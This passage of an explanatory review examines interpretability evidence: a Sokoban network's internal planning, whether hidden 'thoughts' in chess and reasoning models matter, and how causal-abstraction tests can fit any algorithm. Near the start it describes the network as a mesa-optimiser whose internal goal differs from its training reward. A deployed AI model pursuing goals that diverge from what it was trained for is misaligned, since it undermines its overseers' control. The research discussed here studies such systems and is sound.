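The result also shows that the network's evaluation differs from its training reward, which subtracts points for every move. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore call the network a mesa-optimiser, a term from AI safety for a trained system that pursues a goal of its own by internal reasoning. They regard the difference as harmless in this case.

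Ablations show that the network depends more on the path channels than on the others. The researchers erased what a channel had stored from earlier ticks and let the network recompute it from the current board. Doing this to all 59 path channels cut the success rate by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Erasing 37 path channels chosen at random cut it by 41.3 per cent, so the larger number of path channels doesn't explain the difference.

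Reading the channels directly also gave better control than probes did. Editing the agent's path channels changed its next move as intended in 53.2 per cent of trials, while editing along a probe's direction worked in 20.7 per cent. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that probes also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. (Editing the channels that hold the next action worked 99.7 per cent of the time, but this says nothing about planning, since any network that chooses actions must represent its choice somewhere.)

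Their account also explained a failure and suggested how to fix it. The network had trained on 10-by-10 grids, including the outer walls, and on larger grids its routes faded before they connected. In a zigzag maze, it failed on every grid larger than 15 by 15. Multiplying the weights that update the channels by 1.2 let it solve mazes up to 25 by 25. To run the network on these larger grids, the researchers had to replace its output layers with a probe that matched the original moves only 77.9 per cent of the time, but they used the same probe with and without the stronger weights.

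Similar path channels and extension weights appeared in four more networks trained from different random starting points, and most of these also had the pattern of competing directions. The account still doesn't explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the chosen plan for no good reason. Twenty-one channels have no clear meaning.

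These gaps affect what kind of search the network performs. A conventional Sokoban program searches through whole-board positions, so it can find that moving one box now will trap another later. The mechanism in the weights searches for routes across the current board. The corridor experiments show that the network can detect some conflicts between routes, and its long-term channels can store a second push through a square that another box must cross first. But nobody has found it searching through a sequence of hypothetical board positions.

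### Hidden "thoughts" in a chess model

Language models don't have a grid on which a plan would be easy to see. Most language models that reason do so in words, but some feed their last layer's activity back in as the next input without turning it into a word. "Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space", which introduced an early model of this kind called Coconut, suggested that one such "thought" could hold several possible next steps, letting the model explore them in parallel. It compared this to breadth-first search, which examines every option at one depth before going deeper.

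Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, tested whether a chess model depends on its thoughts. He trained the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3 to explain and choose moves, then replaced part of each written explanation with four thoughts. Finally, he applied reinforcement learning, which rewarded legal moves according to their quality. He ran six versions of the model before and after this last stage, on the same 100 positions:

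| Content of the four thoughts | Legal moves before reinforcement learning | Legal moves after |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own thoughts | 48% | 58% |
| One average vector, used everywhere | 48% | 58% |
| Random vectors of the same size | 48% | 60% |
| None (positions removed) | 44% | 57% |
| Padding | 39% | 53% |
| Zeros | 1% | 9% |

Replacing the thoughts with random vectors is the most informative test, because it removes any information they might carry about the board while keeping their usual size. It didn't reduce the number of legal moves at all. Replacing them with zeros made performance collapse, but the model had never received such an input, so the collapse doesn't show that it needed the thoughts' content. In a larger test of the final model on 1,000 positions, removing the thoughts or replacing them with padding did reduce performance by a small but significant amount.

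The thoughts also contained little information about the board. Thoughts from different boards had a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. At one depth, a decoding method identified the next piece in written explanations about 94 per cent of the time but found almost nothing coherent in the thoughts. Kshirsagar concluded that training with thoughts had improved the model's weights, and that the model did not use the thoughts as a scratchpad while choosing a move.

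This is good evidence about legality, but a model can follow the rules without looking ahead. The final model chose the chess program Stockfish's best move in only 9 per cent of positions, and Kshirsagar estimates that random legal moves would do about as well. A model that plays this badly may not search at all. The results also come from one training run. Bush and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jenner and colleagues that did find evidence of look-ahead in a chess network.

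Kshirsagar compares his results with those for Switch, a model that solves mathematics problems with hidden thoughts. Replacing the thoughts with zeros cut Switch's accuracy from 100 to 33.3 per cent, removing them lowered it by 19 percentage points, and replacing them with random vectors lowered it by 9.5. Switch's developers concluded that the thoughts help it solve problems. But they had tested only problems that the model had already solved using its thoughts, and selecting problems this way can by itself produce a drop in accuracy. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 problems, and noise makes 5 right answers wrong and 5 wrong answers right. Its overall score is unchanged, but its score on the original 50 falls from 100 to 90 per cent. Similarly, in the chess model before reinforcement learning, random vectors changed the move in 18 per cent of positions without changing how many of its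 moves were legal.

### A search pattern without a search

A model that performs well would be a fairer test of the search claim. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) trained versions of the small language model GPT-2 to follow chains of links through a graph, a task on which Coconut was right 98 per cent of the time. With each thought, the model gave more probability to the branches that led to the target, the same pattern that Coconut's designers had interpreted as breadth-first search.

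They then trained a control model on the same sequence of lessons, but gave it fixed, learned tokens in place of thoughts, so nothing fed back from one thought to the next. This model showed the same pattern. A version of Coconut that kept the feedback but mixed up the order of its lessons showed the reverse, putting less probability on the right branches at greater depth. The pattern therefore depends on the lessons more than on the feedback. This result alone doesn't rule out search, because the control model could have searched across its layers instead.

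Removing the thoughts tests whether the answers depend on them. The researchers also did this for arithmetic word problems, and for CODI, a model that learns its thoughts by imitating written reasoning:

| Model | Graph task, with thoughts | Without | Arithmetic, with thoughts | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, mixed lessons | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
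| Fixed tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |

Coconut needed its thoughts for arithmetic but not for the graph task, where it showed the search pattern. Since a model might switch to another method when its thoughts are missing, Aswal and colleagues also replaced the thoughts in one run with those copied from a run on a first problem, which had a different answer. On the graph task, this did nothing to restore the first problem's output, while copying the activity for the prompt largely restored it. On arithmetic, copying all the thoughts had a strong effect in both versions of Coconut and in CODI.

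Aswal and colleagues found the directions in each graph thought to which the model's error was most sensitive and amplified them by up to 100 times. In Coconut and the fixed-token model, this changed answers on the graph task far more often than amplifying random directions did. They don't conclude that the thoughts are inert, but argue that influence is a matter of degree and that researchers should measure it before interpreting any pattern they can decode. But the response to amplified directions shows only that later layers can react to them. To be part of a search, the thoughts would have to affect the choice at their normal strength, and the swaps showed no sign of that on the graph task.

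## When interventions can be made to fit any algorithm

Swapping activity between inputs has produced some of the best evidence about language models, such as the finding that Llama adds months as if they were ordinary numbers. But researchers have to choose which activity to swap, and if they search for a swap that produces the result they would expect from an algorithm, they may find one even in a network that doesn't run that algorithm.

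### Causal abstraction

Two algorithms can compute a + b + c. One stores a + b and then adds c, while the other stores b + c and then adds a. They always give the same answer, so no test of outputs can tell them apart.

A single swap can show whether a system that adds three numbers, a, b and c, stores a + b or b + c. Let the base input be (1, 2, 3), which adds up to 6, and the source input be (4, 5, 9). If the system stores a + b, copying the stored value from the source run into the base run replaces 3 with 9, and the answer becomes 9 + 3 = 12. If it stores b + c, the swap replaces 5 with 14, and the answer becomes 1 + 14 = 15. The source needs to be chosen carefully, because with (4, 5, 6) both algorithms would give 12.

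The theory of causal abstraction extends this reasoning to whole systems. It describes both the network and the algorithm as causal models, which consist of variables and a function that computes each variable from earlier ones. An intervention overrides one or more of these functions, for example by fixing a value. The researcher supplies two translations: τ turns a state of the network into a state of the algorithm, and ω turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

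τ(network run with intervention i) = algorithm run with intervention ω(i)

for every intervention i that ω covers. It must make no difference whether the researcher intervenes on the network and then translates the result, or translates the intervention and then runs the algorithm.

In the strictest version, each of the algorithm's variables has its own group of neurons, and no two groups overlap. Geiger and colleagues allow an invertible function, called the alignment map, to re-describe the network's activations in new coordinates before the grouping. The map can be simple, such as a rotation, or very complicated, such as a second neural network.

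Researchers can't try every intervention, so they report interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of tested swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

A score of 100 per cent means that the algorithm correctly predicted the network's output after every swap. A lower score has to be compared with a baseline, because some swaps leave the algorithm's answer unchanged. If half of them do, swapping activity that has no effect on the network's output will still score 50 per cent. The score also covers only the variables that the researcher swaps. For example, swapping a finished sum can't distinguish the clock algorithm for modular addition from the pizza algorithm, because both compute the same sum.

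### Learning what to swap

Networks often spread a variable across many neurons. Geiger and colleagues discuss a network that had learned to recognize when the objects in two pairs either match in both pairs or differ in both. The obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair, then compares the two results. Researchers could not find a separate group of neurons for each pair's comparison, but they found both comparisons after rotating the activations.

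They found the rotation by distributed alignment search. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe the procedure. The researcher chooses a layer and the number of dimensions that each variable should occupy, then performs many swaps and compares the network's outputs with the algorithm's predictions. Gradient descent adjusts the alignment map to reduce the mismatch, while the network's own weights stay fixed. If a variable occupies a single direction v of length 1, the swap is

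h(new) = h(base) + [v·h(source) − v·h(base)] × v

where h is the list of activations. Only the part of the activity that lies along v changes.

This freedom to choose v undermines the test in the first example. Suppose a network holds a, b and c in three neurons and adds them in one step, without computing either partial sum. A swap along the direction (1, 1, 0), scaled to length 1, turns the base activity (1, 2, 3) into (4, 5, 3), and the network outputs 12. A swap along (0, 1, 1), also scaled to length 1, turns it into (1, 6.5, 7.5), and the network outputs 15. Each output matches the corresponding algorithm's prediction, as it does for every pair of inputs, so both algorithms score 100 per cent.

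Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such ambiguity in networks that were trained on simple logical functions and were small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. They found it at every stage. Several circuits (parts of a network) reproduced the behaviour of the whole, and a single circuit had several interpretations. Several algorithms passed the causal tests on the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it. These networks are tiny, but a larger network has more parts that an algorithm could match.

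### Dormant pathways

Even when a learned direction gives the predicted outputs, the network may not normally use it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies a number x. Its three hidden units hold x, 0 and x, and its output is

0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = x

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. The third copies the input to the output. Suppose we swap activity from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction that combines the first two units. The hidden activity changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The third unit still holds 1, because the swap changed the output by using the difference in the first unit to activate a dormant pathway through the second. Judged by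 the output alone, this direction can appear to be where the network stores its input.

Makelov and colleagues argue that the same thing happens in GPT-2 Small. If a sentence introduces Mary and John and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier research found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and that later heads use this signal to pick the other name. It found no important role for layer 8's MLP, the small network that processes each position separately. The MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of its hidden activity have no effect on its output.

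The researchers searched for one direction that carried the position signal in the MLP and another that carried it in the residual stream. They then removed the part of each direction that could not affect later computation. In the table, a reduction of 100 per cent would mean the model was equally likely to predict either name.

| What they swapped | Reduction in preference for the right name | Answers that changed to the wrong name |
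|---|---|---|
| All of the MLP's hidden activity | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The first two rows are the most suspicious. If the MLP carried the position signal, swapping all its activity should have at least as much effect as swapping one direction. The residual-stream direction, by contrast, hardly depends on its disconnected part, and Makelov and colleagues consider it a genuine success for alignment search.

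Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion" and point out that the test can also reject the right answer. In the copying network, the third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), also has a disconnected part. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap from 5 into 1 along this remainder yields only 1.8.

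That calculation leaves the remainder shorter than length 1, whereas Makelov and colleagues' swaps use directions of length 1. Rescaling the remainder to length 1 makes the output 5 again. But the dormant pathway then also passes the test, because removing its disconnected part and rescaling leaves the same direction. So the test can't distinguish the two in this network, with or without rescaling.

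Wu and colleagues also suggest that the copying network may simply copy its input in two ways, as in x − x + x. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between real and dormant units is artificial in this example, since rotating the hidden layer can swap their roles. They argue that the distinction is real in GPT-2, where such a rotation would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream.

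The two teams also disagree about how to interpret the GPT-2 figures. Wu and colleagues regard a direction that changes 4.2 per cent of answers, in a model that gets over 90 per cent right, as a failed search rather than a misleading success. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components often share a signal, and that three components that each removed half of the model's preference for an answer would together reverse that answer. Both points are reasonable. The MLP result would not mislead anyone who required high interchange accuracy, but a search that reached high accuracy through a dormant pathway would be much harder to detect.

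### Parasite features

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found directions that pass interchange tests by combining two unrelated parts of a model's activity. One part distinguishes the inputs, and the other steers the output. Unlike with a dormant pathway, the model may use both parts, but for different purposes.

The experiment began with an algorithm that uses a singular verb after a masculine subject and a plural verb after a feminine one, which no competent English speaker would do. The model would have to continue "The man next to the counter" with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" with "are". Ordinary English text would not teach this rule to Pythia-1b, a language model with a billion parameters, but the model distinguishes men from women and can produce plural verbs.

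Suppose that one direction in the network's activity is −1 for men and 1 for women, and that the verb becomes plural when activity along a second, perpendicular direction rises above zero. All the subjects are singular, so activity along the second direction starts at −1. If a search chooses a direction between the two, copying activity along it from a sentence about a woman into one about a man also pushes the verb towards the plural. With a rotation, the swap can add at most 1 along the second direction, which only reaches the boundary. A map that can also stretch the activity might add 3, which takes it to 2 and produces "are".

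The researchers therefore used rotations followed by an unrestricted linear map on just two dimensions. Adding this map made the swaps strongly effective in Pythia, while rotations alone had weaker, less consistent effects. The researchers also proved that if the inputs form sufficiently tight, well-separated groups and a suitable steering direction exists, some invertible linear map will pass the test. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

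The gender algorithm is implausible, but the second case tests for something researchers had already looked for in language models, the carry in addition. Llama 3.1 8B answers over 99 per cent of two-digit sums correctly. If it used a carry variable, copying that variable's value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Searches using rotations had found no variable with this effect, but a search using the slightly more flexible map found one in layer 20.

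Further results suggest that Llama doesn't use the supposed carry to add. Deleting the two dimensions lowered accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that other components might have compensated, so the small drop isn't conclusive on its own. They also showed that the same method could make the supposed carry change answers by amounts other than 10, which makes no sense for a carry.

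Finally, they moved the activity to different points in the two dimensions and recorded how the output changed. For a genuine feature, whether the subject is singular or plural, sentences already lay in the region that produces the matching verb form. For the carry, sums with and without a carry lay side by side in a region where the answer stayed the same, and the regions that raised or lowered the answer by 10 lay in a perpendicular direction.

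### Any network, any algorithm

With unrestricted alignment maps, the problem becomes completely general. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network, under the input-based swaps that researchers use in practice, if five conditions hold:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
- Different inputs produce different activity in every layer.
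- For every layer and every possible output, some pattern of activity in that layer leads to that output.
- The algorithm's variables fit into the network's layers in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network already gives the right answers.

The proof works because the map can act as a lookup table. Suppose a network has memorised the answers to many sums of the form a + b + c. The map translates its activity for (1, 2, 3) into the number 3, which stands for a + b, and a label that identifies the input. Swapping in the number from (4, 5, 9) changes the 3 to 9 but leaves the label unchanged. No input produces this combination, so the researcher can choose to translate it back into any activity that makes the network output 12, which is 9 + 3. With a different map that stores b + c, the same swap could lead to 15. In both cases, the map in effect runs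 the algorithm for the network. The proof applies this trick layer by layer, using the spare neurons to preserve the information that later steps need.

Such a map might be impossible to find in practice, so Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks as alignment maps. On the task of comparing two pairs of objects, the most complex map was over 80 per cent accurate on a network with random weights. On the task with Mary and John, maps reached 100 per cent accuracy on randomly initialised language models, although these models could not do the task and so did not meet the fifth condition. The 410-million-parameter version of Pythia began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a sufficiently complex map was almost perfectly accurate throughout training.

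Flexible maps can also hide real differences within a network. When the maps were linear, the two comparisons between objects were much harder to find in the third layer than in the first, but this difference disappeared with non-linear maps.

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps will miss variables that a network stores in other ways, but if they allow any map, they learn nothing about the network from succeeding.

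### Rocks, walls and computers

The philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) raised a similar problem. They argued that if any mapping from physical states to computational states is acceptable, almost every object performs almost every computation. Suppose an adding machine passes through three states as it computes 7 + 8, and a rock in the sun passes through three temperatures. Someone could pair each temperature with one of the machine's states and conclude that the rock had computed the sum. Searle's example was a wall that runs a word processor under a suitable mapping.

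David Chalmers replied in 1996 that an implementation must match the computation's causal structure and not just one sequence of states. Each part of the computation's state must correspond to a part of the object, and these parts must affect one another in the right way even in situations that never arise. If the sum had been 7 + 2, the adding machine would not have carried, but the rock would still have warmed up in the same way.

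This reply answers the rock example but not Sutter and colleagues' theorem, because their maps assign each variable its own part of the re-described network, and the swaps have the right effects. Geiger and colleagues accept that the theorem is an even stronger triviality argument than the earlier ones, but still defend causal abstraction as an account of what it means to implement a computation. They argue that researchers can use the map to control the network, however strange the map is. For any change to one of the algorithm's variables, the map specifies a corresponding change to the network, and the network then gives the predicted answer.

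They illustrate a drawback of this position with a circuit that compares two pairs of objects. The circuit computes the final answer directly from all four objects. It also checks whether the first two match, but doesn't use the result to compute the answer. Under a suitable map, this circuit still implements the algorithm that compares each pair and then compares the results. To imitate a change in the first comparison, the researcher has to rewrite the function that computes the final answer.

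Geiger and colleagues concede that many people would deny that the circuit really uses the algorithm, and they attribute this intuition to our standards for good explanations. Implementation, in their minimal sense, may be easy, but a good explanation should also let us predict what the system will do in new situations. If a child who compares pairs of shapes and faces has learned a general way to recognise sameness, the child should also succeed with arrows. An elaborate map fitted to the original examples gives no reason to expect success on new ones.

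This defence keeps the definition consistent but leaves most of the scientific question unanswered. The claim that the network implements the algorithm no longer distinguishes a circuit that depends on the first comparison from one that ignores it, so researchers need other evidence to tell them apart.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to restrict the alignment map, for instance to linear functions. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly as Pythia learned the task, whereas complex maps succeeded from the start. But networks don't always store information linearly. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that use the size of a symbol's activity to store its position in a sequence. They knew of no pretrained large language model with a non-linear causal variable, though a search limited to linear maps would be unlikely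 to find one. Parasite features show that restricting maps to linear ones isn't sufficient either.

Researchers can also test the map on inputs unlike those used to find it. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. Wu and colleagues make a related criticism of another experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues learned a separate direction for each pair of facts, such as the locations of two landmarks, and tested it on the same pair. A direction that only makes the model repeat the source input's answer would pass this test.

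Testing on new inputs doesn't expose every false result, because the parasite features also worked on held-out examples. Detecting them required different interventions, such as deleting the supposed carry or trying to make it add the wrong amount. Each extra test takes work, and a failed test may mean either that the algorithm is wrong or that the search found only part of the variable.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns about false positives. Researchers can guard against them by training the same kind of map on a network with random weights, as they would with a probe, and checking whether it scores as well. This requires a second search, ideally repeated over several random networks. The comparison would probably not reveal the gender parasite, because a random network has no reliable way to make a verb plural, so the search would fail there and succeed in Pythia.

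Statistical guarantees address a different source of error, which is passing a test by chance. A researcher who tries 40 locations, each with a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, has an 87 per cent chance of at least one false success if the tests are independent. Choosing the best of many TD features in Llama raised the same concern. Stopping an experiment as soon as the score looks good also makes the score unreliable.

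Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats each score as an estimate of an average over a stated set of inputs and interventions. If the researcher fixes the number of swaps in advance, the simplest guarantee needs

n ≥ log(2/δ) / (2ε²)

swaps to estimate the average to within ε, with a probability of error of at most δ. For a margin of 5 percentage points and 95 per cent confidence, that is 738 swaps. Asiaee also provides intervals that remain valid if the researcher checks the results after every swap and stops at any time. Some of these take advantage of consistent results and need far fewer swaps, and researchers who test many locations can divide the permitted error among them.

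Asiaee's experiments also show how much a score depends on the choice of interventions. One simplified version of an image-recognition network agreed with the original 99.0 per cent of the time when each hidden unit had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, but only 68.9 per cent of the time when the chance was 50 per cent. A report that gave only the first figure would make the simplification look much more faithful.

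In GPT-2, Asiaee changed the prompt, restored selected attention heads to their normal activity, and measured how much of the model's normal preference for the right name returned. A circuit of 13 heads restored at least 95 per cent of it, which took 357 trials to guarantee. A circuit of three heads met the same threshold, which took 840 trials to guarantee. Since both circuits have this guarantee, it doesn't show which one better describes how the model works. Asiaee notes that the method makes the estimate reliable but can't show that the proposed explanation captures the real causal structure. With enough trials, it could certify the effect of the false carry in Llama as firmly as that of a real one.
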